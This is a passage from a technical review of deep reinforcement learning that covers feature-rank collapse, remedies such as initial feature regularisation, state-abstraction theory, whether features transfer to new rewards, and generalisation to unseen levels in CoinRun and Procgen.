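The last pattern to fade has $\lambda = 1$. If the agent can get from any state to any other, this pattern has the same value everywhere, so the features become almost identical for all states before they vanish. Lyle and colleagues show that the feature rank then tends to 0 and, under mild conditions, the effective rank tends to 1.

Real networks take larger steps than the equations assume, and their heads learn too. When Lyle and Rowland let the heads learn in a simulated grid of four rooms, a feature at first resembled the slow patterns but ended up resembling one that alternates rapidly. The equations also leave out a danger in the many networks that use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit whose input is negative for every screen receives no gradient and may never recover. Lyle and colleagues argue that features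 near zero are more likely to get stuck this way.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Pong

If this theory is roughly right, the features of agents with many value heads should degrade most when reward is rare. Lyle and colleagues compared several agents on Atari games, including Pong, where every rally ends in a point for one side, and Montezuma's Revenge, where an untrained agent almost never scores. Feature rank was lower in Montezuma's Revenge, and it declined consistently only in games with rare reward. The largest collapse was in QR-DQN, whose many outputs estimate different quantiles of the return and must all learn to be zero when there is no reward.

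The comparison uses three runs per agent and game, and Pong differs from Montezuma's Revenge in much more than its reward. A modified Pong is closer to a controlled test. The game is the same, but the reward no longer counts the points the agent loses, so an unskilled agent gets almost no feedback. In one unlucky run, the rank of the features collapsed, and the agent made progress only after the rank had recovered.

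Lyle and colleagues also measured capacity loss, a form of plasticity loss, by training saved copies of each agent to match the outputs of a randomly initialised network. Copies saved later in training did modestly worse in most games. This decline also appeared in games with frequent reward, unlike the decline in feature rank.

Changing targets are enough to cause capacity loss, even without reinforcement learning, if the network is small for its task. In another experiment, which used no reward or bootstrapping, networks learned 30 sets of random targets, one after another, for the same thousand images of handwritten digits. Small networks did worse on later sets, while networks with about a million parameters did better.

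### Two remedies

Lyle and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by anchoring the network to its starting point. They added ten linear heads to the last hidden layer and trained them to reproduce their own initial outputs, multiplied by $\beta = 100$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(g_i(x;\theta) - \beta\, g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2\right].$$

Here $g_i(x;\theta)$ is the output of head $i$ for screen $x$ under the current weights, and $\theta_0$ denotes the initial weights. To match these targets, the features must still distinguish many of the screens that the untrained network distinguished. The method is called initial feature regularisation, or InFeR. Its targets come from random weights, so they contain no information about how to play.

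Lyle and colleagues added InFeR to Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN. Performance improved on average across 57 Atari games, mostly in those where Rainbow had played much worse than humans. The gain in Montezuma's Revenge was large. Double DQN, a simpler agent, never scored in that game until InFeR was added, after which it overtook plain Rainbow late in training, even though it explored only by occasionally pressing random buttons.

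InFeR seems to work by changing how the whole network learns, since giving the value head the outputs of a second, random network as extra features did not help. InFeR slowed learning in some games, such as Asteroids, but doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed the slowdown.

Lyle and colleagues conclude that poor exploration is only part of the reason why agents fail when reward is rare. This is probably right, but the scores don't cleanly separate the effects of exploration from those of the features. An agent whose value estimates differ from screen to screen may also explore differently, and that may be why it finds its first reward.

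The other remedy gives the heads something other than zero to predict. Lyle and Rowland attached many heads to the shared features, each of which learned the value function of its own randomly generated reward. In their theory, the features then converge to

$$(I-\gamma P)^{-1}Z$$

for some random matrix $Z$, and therefore do not collapse. The inverse equals $I + \gamma P + \gamma^2P^2 + \dots$, which adds up discounted visits to future states. So these targets reflect how the states connect, which InFeR's targets do not.

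Double DQN with random-reward prediction performed well in Montezuma's Revenge and in the modified Pong. Lyle and Rowland expected it to do worse in games with frequent reward, but it often did better, though learning in Seaquest became unstable. Lyle and colleagues later found that random rewards can hinder agents in complex games with frequent reward, presumably because they interfere with learning the real reward.

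### Is low rank a cause or a symptom?

In games where Rainbow did not reach human level, agents with low feature rank scored less than half as much as the average human. Agents with high feature rank tended to do better, but a high rank did not guarantee progress. Lyle and colleagues infer that an agent needs a high enough rank to learn, but that rank alone is not enough. The agent also has to explore and work out which of its actions earned the reward.

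Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, cast doubt on whether a high effective rank is even necessary for good performance. Rank and score rose together when they trained offline DQN agents under a narrow range of settings, but the correlation disappeared across a much broader range. Some agents with collapsed features scored as well as the best, and some with high-rank features played badly. Among networks with ReLU units, where the link was strongest, performance was poor only when the rank was severely low.

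They also measured how much individual choices changed the effective rank at the end of training. Replacing ReLU with tanh, a smooth function that doesn't cut off negative inputs, raised it by about 67 directions. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered it by about 54. Switching from Asterix to Gravitar, a game with rare reward, lowered it by only about 9, so the design of the network mattered far more than the choice between these two games. But these agents learned from recorded play and did not have to find the rewards themselves, so the experiment is weak evidence about an agent that never sees a reward.

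Late in training, the collapse came mainly from dead ReLU units, those that output zero for every input. Each dead unit contributes nothing to $\Phi$ and so lowers the highest rank the layer can reach. Gulcehre and colleagues found dead units and collapsed rank even in behaviour cloning with a large learning rate. Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy recorded actions and involves no bootstrapping. So although bootstrapping caused the collapse in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, other kinds of training can produce it too. TD-trained networks did collapse at lower learning rates than cloned ones.

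Policy networks can collapse as well. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO's policy network lost rank in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight robot-control set-ups. In the worst cases, every unit in the last hidden layer died, and the policy gave the same action probabilities in every state. PPO has a safeguard that stops an update from pushing an action's probability too far in the state where the agent took it. But if the features for different states are nearly parallel, an update for one state also moves the policy in the others, and the safeguard stops working.

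In most of the environments, the critic's rank dropped only after the policy had got worse and rewards had become rarer, so low rank in the critic cannot have started the failure there. A related problem arises in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026). On gridworld tasks with rare reward, plain PPO agents had a lower effective rank than agents that also learned to predict a text description of their situation. But rank also rises when an agent learns to complete its task, so the comparison cannot show that higher rank led to better play.

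Interventions are more informative than correlations, but their results are mixed. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty, $\sigma_{\max}^2 - \sigma_{\min}^2$, to discourage any one direction from dominating. It improved offline DQN on all 16 Atari games they tried, with a median gain of 74.5%. For agents that played while learning, it raised Rainbow's median performance by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. Gulcehre and colleagues found that a heavily weighted auxiliary loss kept the rank high but made the agents play worse. Moalla and colleagues penalised large changes in the policy network's features from one round of training to the next. This raised the rank and prevented the collapse in performance in two Atari games, but it also made the policy more stable overall, so the higher rank may not be the only reason performance held up.

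Moalla and colleagues also provide the most direct test of rare reward. In the game Phoenix, where points come often, PPO benefited when the actor and critic shared an encoder. But when the researchers hid each reward from the agent with a probability of 90%, leaving the game's images and rules unchanged, sharing the encoder became harmful. This matches what they saw in Gravitar, where the critic's features collapsed first and a shared encoder passed the damage on to the policy. Hiding rewards at random also makes them noisier, so rarity may not be the whole explanation.

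### Does a better network solve the problem?

Recent work has weakened the case for treating low rank or inactive units as the underlying problem. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, separate feature collapse from another failure that often comes with it, value estimates that grow without limit. They trained simulated robots using soft actor-critic, a method that learns values by bootstrapping, with very wide critics and up to 16 gradient steps per simulation step. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the agents kept improving even though more than three quarters of the critic's units became dormant, meaning that they hardly responded to any input.

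In two other tasks, Walker2d and Ant, some runs diverged and others did not. The share of dormant units early in training predicted which runs would diverge no better than chance. The early growth of the value estimates was a much better predictor. Between a run that diverged and one that didn't, the estimates had grown faster in the diverging run 78% of the time in Walker2d and 98% of the time in Ant. The drop in rank after learning began predicted divergence about as well, but when Bu and colleagues looked at the timing in detail, the drop usually started slightly after the growth in values.

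Collapse didn't make the HalfCheetah agents fail, but it probably lowered their returns. When Bu and colleagues periodically reset the critic, the agents ended with higher returns in all six paired comparisons.

Changes to the network can prevent some of these failures without a new training signal. Gulcehre and colleagues had already found that recurrent networks with tanh units kept their rank on a 3D navigation task, while those with ReLU units collapsed. Bu and colleagues tested layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in a layer to a standard mean and spread. In Walker2d, 17 of 32 critics diverged without normalisation and none of 32 diverged with it, but the normalised agents had a lower median return. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) describes two further results from the same year. Castanyer and colleagues reduced plasticity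 loss with connections that skip layers and an optimiser that accounts for curvature, and Obando-Ceron and colleagues reduced feature collapse by giving the features a sparse, structured form.

In *R2R2* (2026), adding a loss that discourages features from duplicating each other made the effective rank noticeably higher and more stable, even in SimbaV2, which uses normalisation throughout. The network was tested on making a simulated humanoid run, with 20 gradient steps per simulation step.

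These robot tasks reward the agent for its movement throughout the episode, so they are a poor guide to games like Montezuma's Revenge. A better design might well keep the features from collapsing during a long stretch without reward. But in Bu and colleagues' experiments, the effective rank was usually highest before training, when the features were random. A maze agent that preserved such features perfectly would be ready to learn from its first success, but it would not yet have learned which details of the image matter for reaching the exit.

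## Do features learned for one reward serve another?

An encoder trained only to get the maze agent to the exit may discard details, such as keys, that a different reward would make important. Theory shows which kinds of features would remain useful if the reward changed, but we need experiments to find out which kinds networks learn.

### Three grades of state abstraction

A state abstraction $\phi$ sorts states into groups, and an agent that receives only the group cannot tell the states in it apart. An encoder groups two states whenever it gives them the same features. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) classifies abstractions by what the states in a group must have in common. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment with states, actions and rewards.) Three of the paper's five types matter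 here.

The coarsest grade keeps only the optimal action, so two states may share a group if the same action is best in both. The next keeps the optimal values:

$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\; Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)\quad\text{for every action } a,$$

where $Q^*$ is the expected return from an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The finest keeps the reward and the dynamics. Two states in the same group must then satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

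$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)\quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'\in G}P(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in G}P(s'\mid s_2,a).$$

So each action earns the same reward in both states, and its chance of leading to any given group is the same from both. In his lecture slides, Hanna, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, treats "model-irrelevance" and "bisimulation" as two names for this property. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* shows that model-irrelevance implies bisimulation but not the reverse, so bisimulation can merge more states. This difference doesn't affect the argument below.

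States that meet the finest condition also have equal optimal values, and states with equal optimal values share a best action. A coarser grade lets an encoder merge more states but gives weaker guarantees, which Walsh, Li and Littman summarise in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. With either of the two finer grades, Q-learning on the groups still finds an optimal policy for the original task. If the groups preserve only the optimal action, it can settle on a worse policy. Suppose "left" is the best move in two states, but it leads to a return of 10 in one and 1 in the other. If the states are merged, they share one value estimate, so an agent choosing which of them to head for cannot tell which is better. The PPO agent that Halvagal and colleagues studied tended towards this coarsest grade, since its features grouped maze positions by their best move.

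Walsh and colleagues also proposed a method for transferring an abstraction to new tasks. The method solves several source tasks and keeps every variable that matters in at least one of them. In their example, a small grid, the state consists of a column, a row, a colour and a counter. An abstraction that preserves the optimal values must include the colour, because the penalty for one useless action depends on it. The column alone is enough to preserve the optimal action, but planning with only the column gives a suboptimal policy in new tasks.

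Even for the finer grades, the guarantees about new tasks assume many source tasks. Walsh and colleagues warn that with only a few, the abstraction may omit a variable needed for a new task, and an agent trained on a single reward has only one source task.

### Two keys

Suppose an agent starts each episode in one of two states, with equal probability. In one, "left" picks up a red key, and in the other, a blue key. Either key is worth 1, "right" is worth nothing, and the episode then ends. The optimal values are the same in both states:

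$$Q^*(\text{left})=1,\qquad Q^*(\text{right})=0.$$

An encoder can therefore give both states the same feature vector and still play perfectly. All three grades allow this, because even the finest compares states by the rewards of the current task, and nothing in that task depends on the colour.

Now the designers change the reward, so that a red key pays 1 and a blue key pays −1. They freeze the encoder and train a new head. If the features are the same in both states, the head must choose "left" with the same probability $p$ in both, and the average return is

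$$\tfrac12\,(p\cdot 1)+\tfrac12\,(p\cdot(-1))=0$$

whatever $p$ is. No head can do better, however large it is or however long it trains. If the features differ, a head can learn to take the red key and leave the blue one, for an average return of

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0=0.5.$$

Real networks seldom map two different images to exactly the same vector, but mapping them to nearly the same vector also causes trouble. If the two vectors differ by only 0.01 along a single direction, a linear head needs a weight of 200 on that direction to output 1 for one image and −1 for the other. Training may take a long time to reach a weight that large.

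Under Walsh and colleagues' proposed rule, a second source task in which colour mattered would have prevented the merger. Proofs that extend this idea show that an agent able to pursue enough different goals must have learned a model of its world.

### What the reward leaves open

The original reward permits the merger but does not require it. An encoder that keeps the keys separate predicts the values just as well, so the loss is the same for both. Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the extreme case. If the aim is to fit one value function, a single feature is enough, namely the value itself:

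$$\phi(s)=V^\pi(s),\qquad \text{head weight}=1.$$

The feature gives zero error but is useless for almost anything else. Bellemare and colleagues call this solution unsatisfying and argue that a good representation should serve some broader goal.

Which solution a network reaches depends on its initial weights and how it learns. Random initial features usually separate the two keys because their images differ, so the network would represent them alike only if training removed that difference. Bootstrapped networks tend to use fewer and fewer feature directions as they train, which might remove it, but a short training run might leave it intact.

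The same problem can arise without a change of reward. In a maze whose exit is behind a locked door, an agent that has not yet learned to use the door gets the same return with or without the key. Features that fit its current values may therefore omit whether it has the key, information it will need once it learns to use the door.

Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020) study this systematically in *The Value-Improvement Path*. A value-improvement path is a sequence of value functions $Q_0, Q_1,\dots,Q^*$, each at least as high as the one before for every state and action. They point out that there is almost no guarantee that features fitted to one function on the path will fit the next. The strongest theoretical guarantee is that they will fit it no worse than the current value function would if it were the only feature.

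They also extend an earlier theorem about policy iteration, which alternates between estimating a policy's values and improving the policy. If the features can fit every value function that the algorithm meets to within $\epsilon$, the final policy falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is $19{,}800\,\epsilon$. In a maze where the return never exceeds 1, it is uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00005. The bound gives a reason to care about the whole path, but it doesn't estimate how much the fit matters in practice.

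Dabney and colleagues trained Double DQN agents on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each, saving the network every 2 million. For each saved network, they measured how well a linear head on its features could fit the value estimates of the 15 networks saved before it and the 15 saved after. They compared the plain agent with agents that had additional prediction tasks. Agents whose features fit later value functions better usually played better in the end.

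The best agents also learned the values of their own earlier policies, or mixtures of them. This roughly doubled the baseline's mean and median scores. All these extra values are sums of the same game reward, so the agents were still learning from reward alone. This suggests that part of the narrowness comes from fitting one value function at a time, rather than from reward itself. But learning the extra values might also help in other ways, such as by keeping the features from collapsing. The averages also come from only three runs per game.

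### One maze, 173 goals

The most extensive test of features under a new reward comes from Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent sees an image of a 15-by-15 maze and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal that the image does not show. They trained DQN agents on one goal, froze the encoders, and trained a new value network on each one for a different goal. With 150 encoders and 173 possible goals, the experiment covered 25,950 combinations. They mainly compared the results with a DQN agent that learned each goal from scratch.

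Only the reward's location changed, so the walls and moves were the same ones the encoder had learned from. Even so, networks that used ordinary ReLU units and no extra training signal did worse on average than networks trained from scratch. Their features helped with goals close to the original one, measured by how easy they were to reach from it rather than by straight-line distance. For distant goals, many ReLU encoders did barely better than feeding raw pixels straight into the value network.

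This is what we would expect if the encoders had merged positions that they didn't need to distinguish for the first goal. But Wang and colleagues found that a different activation function largely prevented the problem. The fuzzy tiling activation (FTA) divides a range of values into bins, 20 in most of these networks, and replaces each number with one output per bin. Only the outputs for the number's own bin and those near it are non-zero. With 20 bins, an encoder's 32 features become 640, most of them zero for any given image. FTA encoders trained on the same single goal, without any extra training signal, transferred well to both near and distant goals.

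The number of features doesn't explain the difference, because ReLU encoders with 640 features also did badly on distant goals. The comparison wasn't easier for FTA either, since agents with FTA also learned faster from scratch. So the reward did not determine how reusable the features were.

Extra training signals helped some ReLU encoders. The most useful was learning the values of five additional goals, at the centre and corners of the maze, which fits the idea that networks trained on more rewards merge fewer states. But no extra signal made ReLU features transfer well to the most distant goals, and learning the five goals made FTA features worse.

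The results also depended on the form of the head. With a linear head, no frozen encoder beat learning from scratch, but a value network with two hidden layers could make good use of many of the encoders. The encoders evidently held some of the necessary information in a form that a linear head could not extract, and a linear probe could miss it for the same reason.

### Can one predict which features will transfer?

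Wang and colleagues also measured six properties of each encoder and compared them with its performance on new goals. Two of these properties apply directly to the key example. For states $i$ and $j$, let $d_s$ be the distance between their feature vectors and $d_v$ the difference between their estimated values. One property, complexity reduction, is high when the average of $d_v/d_s$ is low, meaning that states with very different values also have very different features. This makes the values easier for a head to compute. In the near-merger above, this ratio would be 100 under the new reward, because the state with the red key would be worth 1 and the state with the blue key, where "right" is now the best move, would be worth 0.

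The other is diversity, which is meant to show whether states with similar values keep distinct features:

$$\text{diversity}=1-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\min\left(\frac{d_v/\max d_v}{d_s/\max d_s+0.01},\,1\right).$$

Suppose two states differ in value by 2% of the maximum. If their features also differ by 2%, the fraction is $0.02/0.03$, or 0.67, which lowers diversity. If the features differ by 50%, the fraction is only 0.04. An encoder whose single feature is the value would have a diversity close to zero, since its feature distances match its value distances.

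However, the measure does not register when two states have identical features. Their estimated values are then identical too, so the fraction is zero and the pair counts as perfectly diverse. The formula can detect features that follow the value function too closely, but it would miss the exact merger in the two-key example.

The remaining properties are:

- dynamics awareness, which is high when successive states have more similar features than random pairs of states;
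- orthogonality, which is high when the feature vectors of different states are close to perpendicular;
- sparsity, the share of features that are zero;
- non-interference, which is high when an update for some states does little damage to the estimates for others.

Among ReLU encoders, those with low diversity or low complexity reduction clearly transferred worse. FTA encoders scored higher on both properties than any ReLU encoder, which may be why they transferred better. But among FTA encoders, the ones that transferred best had some of the lowest scores. For most properties, encoders with extreme scores did not perform best, and ReLU encoders with nearly the same score could perform very differently.

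These correlations are across encoders that also differ in other ways, and they have not been consistent between studies. *Emergent Representations in Reinforcement Learning and Their Properties* (Wang, 2020), an earlier and smaller study by the same first author, found that encoders with high orthogonality always transferred well without fine-tuning. In the larger study, encoders with medium orthogonality transferred best.

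The earlier study also includes an experiment that resembles the two-key example. In a game called Picky Eater, an agent moves through four rooms containing six green and six red fruits. Each green fruit gives a reward of +1 and each red fruit gives −1. After training, Wang swapped the two rewards. Unlike the original keys, the fruits have different rewards from the start, so training encourages the encoder to represent colour. It does less to encourage a precise representation of the routes to red fruits than of the routes to green ones.

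Encoders trained without an extra signal specialised in the original task. Their specialisation score, defined as one minus diversity, fell sharply when they were used with the swapped reward. Encoders that had also learned to predict their own next features, or to estimate the value of red fruits, did particularly well after the swap.

A linear probe for the colour of one fruit did especially badly on the encoders that had learned to predict their next features, yet these encoders were among the best at the new task. Their value networks had hidden layers, so they could use information that a linear probe cannot decode. The result comes from one fruit position in one game, but it weakens the case for using linear probes to judge whether features will serve a new reward.

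### When features fail on their own game

Transfer between different games changes the images and rules as well as the reward, so a failure has more possible causes. In *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, Tyo and Lipton (2020) trained Rainbow agents on three Atari games, Berzerk, Krull and River Raid. They then copied the first two or four of the network's five layers into a new agent, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained the new agent on one of the three games. Some new agents were trained on the same game their copied layers came from, a control that helps to separate the possible causes. They ran 111 trials, with three runs for each combination.

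The benefit of copying layers varied widely. On Berzerk, copied layers from Berzerk itself made almost no difference, and four frozen layers from another game lowered the final score. On Krull, four frozen layers from Krull itself led to faster learning and higher scores than training from scratch. Two frozen layers from Berzerk also helped, while two from River Raid did not. Layers from one game could help in a second even though layers from the second did not help in the first.

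The most surprising result came from River Raid, where all six combinations with frozen copied layers did worse than training from scratch, including those that used River Raid's own layers. With four layers frozen, the new agents had to learn only a linear output layer. A good one existed, because the original agent had used it, but the new agents still failed to learn a useful policy.

A likely explanation for this failure is that a new head is hard to train by bootstrapping, even on features that can support a good policy. The head starts with random estimates, which determine both its training targets and the agent's actions. Neither a change of reward nor missing information can explain the failure, because the game and its reward were the same and the features had been enough for the original agent. Without a same-task control, researchers studying transfer may mistake the difficulty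 of training a new head for a flaw in the features.

Frozen features can work well on new versions of the same game. Wang and colleagues trained Rainbow for 200 million frames on the default versions of Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout, then froze the encoder and trained a new head on other versions of each game. The learned features generally beat training from scratch, even in versions of Freeway with heavier traffic and different vehicles. Frozen random features mostly failed, so the benefit came from what the encoder had learned.

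The new agents trained for only 10 million frames, which favours features that need no further training. With a longer run, the agents that started from scratch might have caught up. These versions also change a game's appearance and rules more than its reward, so they are weaker evidence about new rewards than the maze with 173 goals.

### Freezing and fine-tuning

Freezing the encoder tests what its features already contain, while fine-tuning, which lets the copied layers keep learning, tests whether those features are a good starting point. If the encoder gives the same features to two inputs that the new reward requires the network to tell apart, layers trained on top of the frozen encoder cannot separate them. Fine-tuning may still learn to separate them, but with more training.

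In the two-key example, suppose the head estimates the value of "left" as $w\cdot x$, where $x$ is the shared feature vector, and the old head still outputs 1 for both keys. Under the new reward, the error is 0 for the red key and −2 for the blue key. Gradient descent has no error to correct on the red key, but it pushes the blue key's features in the direction $-2w$. Because the two images contain different pixels, the encoder can change its response to one more than to the other, and the features begin to separate. They can't separate this way if the relevant units are dead, and they may separate slowly at first if the head is new and its weights $w$ are small.

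In Tyo and Lipton's experiments, fine-tuning usually worked better than freezing. On River Raid, all six combinations did worse than training from scratch with freezing, but only two did with fine-tuning. On Berzerk, fine-tuning made little difference.

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, show that how the original agent trained also matters. They trained DQN on the default versions of four Atari games for 50 million frames, then fine-tuned the whole network on other versions for another 50 million. Some of the original agents trained with two common forms of regularisation, neither of which adds information about the game: dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights.

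The table gives average scores over five runs.

| New version of the game | Fine-tuned, plain | Fine-tuned, regularised | From scratch, 50M frames | From scratch, 100M frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: heavier, faster traffic | 22.5 | 25.4 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Freeway: the same, with harsher collisions | 17.4 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Freeway: cars change speed | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| Hero: start at level 5 | 496.7 | 4104.6 | 1425.2 | 5026.8 |
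| Hero: start at level 10 | 92.5 | 211.0 | 326.1 | 323.5 |
| Breakout: hidden bricks | 69.1 | 96.1 | 67.6 | 55.2 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields | 926.1 | 1033.5 | 753.6 | 979.7 |
| Space Invaders: the same, with a wider ship | 799.4 | 920.0 | 698.5 | 906.9 |
| Space Invaders: hidden aliens | 574.1 | 583.0 | 518.0 | 567.7 |

After fine-tuning, regularised agents did better than plain ones in all nine versions, and better than agents trained from scratch for 50 million frames in eight. For a single new task, the fairer comparison is with agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames, because that equals the fine-tuned agents' total experience. Regularised agents beat these in six versions, and plain agents did in four. If one original agent is fine-tuned for several new versions, however, its first 50 million frames count only once.

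The Hero results are especially noisy, with standard deviations above 1,700 for several level 5 scores. But plain fine-tuning scored well below a fresh network at both levels. Fine-tuning lets the encoder recover whatever it discarded, so lost information is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The old weights may have become harder to train, or the old policy may have kept the agent from useful experience.

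A good result after fine-tuning doesn't necessarily show that the features are good either. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road and earns a point only when it reaches the other side. Farebrother and colleagues suggest that the old network helps in the versions with heavy traffic mainly because it already tends to move up the screen, and so finds rewards sooner. If so, it helps by solving the exploration problem.

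Their experiments with partial transfer support this. They copied only the regularised agent's convolutional layers and gave the later layers random weights. In Freeway with heavier, faster traffic, this lowered the score from 25.4 to 0.7, below the 4.8 of an agent trained from scratch, so nearly all of the benefit had come from the later layers. In Space Invaders with moving shields, the score fell only from 1033.5 to 998.1, still far above the 753.6 from scratch. Most of the benefit there came from the early layers. At level 10 of Hero, the score rose from 211.0 to 455.2, so copying the later layers had hurt performance.

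## How well do reward-trained agents handle levels they have not seen?

A new level is an easier test than a new reward, because an agent that has learned how to find exits should need no further training. Many agents still fail it, and for years the usual evaluations hid these failures.

### A test set for games

In supervised learning, researchers test a network on examples kept out of its training data, but Atari researchers usually trained and tested an agent on the same game, so it could get a high score by memorising what to do. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) mentions an extreme example called Brute, an algorithm that ignores the screen and searches for a good fixed sequence of button presses. Brute once outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

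Researchers commonly added randomness to tests to guard against memorisation. With sticky actions, for example, the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one. This disrupts a fixed sequence of actions, but Zhang and colleagues found that it does not reveal whether a neural network has memorised its levels. Agents trained on only 10 mazes did badly in new ones, yet they kept scoring highly in the training mazes under sticky actions, random starting positions or both. Sticky actions pushed the agents only slightly off course, and their convolutional networks could handle such small deviations.

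Procedural generation allows a better test because a program builds each level from a random seed, so researchers can train an agent on one set of seeds and test it on another. Zhang and colleagues did this with mazes that contained objects to collect and objects to avoid, where a perfect run earned 2.1. The agents learned to play the training mazes perfectly whether there were 10 or 10,000. In new mazes of the simplest type, the best convolutional agents averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

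The same researchers also measured how much the agents could memorise. In the training mazes, they reversed each object's reward with a probability of 50% and kept the result fixed whenever the same maze came up again. The agents could not tell from an object's appearance whether it was good or bad, so they had to remember individual mazes to score highly. They still averaged 2.0 on 1,000 such mazes and 1.2 on 10,000. The limit can be much lower in other tasks. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a simulated throwing arm easily memorised random rewards with one training seed but struggled with 100.

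### CoinRun

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced CoinRun, a game designed to measure the generalisation gap. A character starts at the left end of a level and must pass fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. The coin is the only reward. The researchers trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. They also trained agents on an unlimited supply of levels, of which each agent saw about two million. They used two encoders, a small one with three convolutional layers from early Atari work and a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

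| Training levels | Small encoder: training | Small encoder: new levels | IMPALA: training | IMPALA: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of the new ones. Overfitting was substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels. For the network with the small encoder, the gap between success rates on training and new levels was still 12 percentage points at 4,000 training levels, but it fell to just under 2 points at 16,000.

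A success rate of two thirds is still better than chance. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that random actions averaged a reward of 3.28 in a later version of CoinRun. The coin is worth 10 in that version, so random actions reached it in about a third of the levels. If the original game is similar, even agents trained on 100 levels had learned something that carried over to unseen levels.

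The number of levels an agent needs depends heavily on the game. In RandomMazes, another environment from the CoinRun study, the agent sees only a patch of 9 by 9 cells around itself and has to remember where it has been. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 mazes, they solved 99% and 87%, and the gap closed only at 128,000 mazes.

### Procgen and the fixed sequence

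CoinRun became the first of 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The games include mazes, platform games and space shooters. The researchers trained PPO agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game for 200 million steps. In almost every game, agents strongly overfitted small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and unseen ones. In a few games the gap was small only because the agents also played the training levels badly.

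In another experiment, the researchers presented levels the way Atari games do. Every episode began at the same first level, the agent had to complete each level to reach the next in a fixed sequence, and the episode ended at the first failure. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, so their training scores suggested real progress. When the researchers drew the levels at random at test time, the scores showed that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

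The sequence had no end, but the agents rarely got beyond the 20th level, so in effect they trained on about 20 levels. Each game rewarded the same things as in ordinary training, but the agents had too little variety to learn from. A test on the same sequence would not have revealed this problem.

### Why training scores can rise with more levels

A supervised network usually fits a large training set less well than a small one. Reward-trained agents follow this pattern only up to a certain number of training levels. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins per level, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with about 410,000. The score on new levels rose throughout this range, from 2.2 to 15.2. Training scores also rose in many Procgen games once there were enough training levels.

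Both benchmark studies attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Some levels are much easier than others, and an agent that learns a general skill on the easy ones can use that skill to reach rewards on the hard ones. An agent trained on only 100 levels can memorise the easy ones, which doesn't help it with the rest. When there are too many levels to memorise, the agent improves mainly by learning skills that work across levels, which also raises its training score.

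This is an interpretation of the curves, but it fits what is known about rare reward, since skills learned on other levels may lead to an agent's first success on a hard one.

### What narrows the gap

Training on more levels is the most reliable way to improve performance on new ones, but changing the network can also help a great deal, even with the same number of training levels. In the CoinRun table, switching from the small encoder to IMPALA raised the share of new levels solved from 70.5% to 80.3% with 500 training levels. Cobbe and colleagues found on Procgen that widening the IMPALA network improved generalisation further, while the small network almost completely failed to train.

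The network's structure matters as well as its size. Zhang and colleagues compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones, which have separate weights for every position in the image. Both earned the maximum reward of 2.1 on 1,000 training mazes. In new mazes, the convolutional agents averaged 2.0 and the fully connected ones 1.6. An object in these mazes has the same value wherever it appears, which suits a network that applies the same filters across the whole image.

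In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues tested several remedies from supervised learning on agents with 500 training levels:

- an L2 penalty;
- dropout, which helped less than the L2 penalty;
- batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations using the statistics of the current batch;
- data augmentation, here covering random rectangles of each image with random colours.

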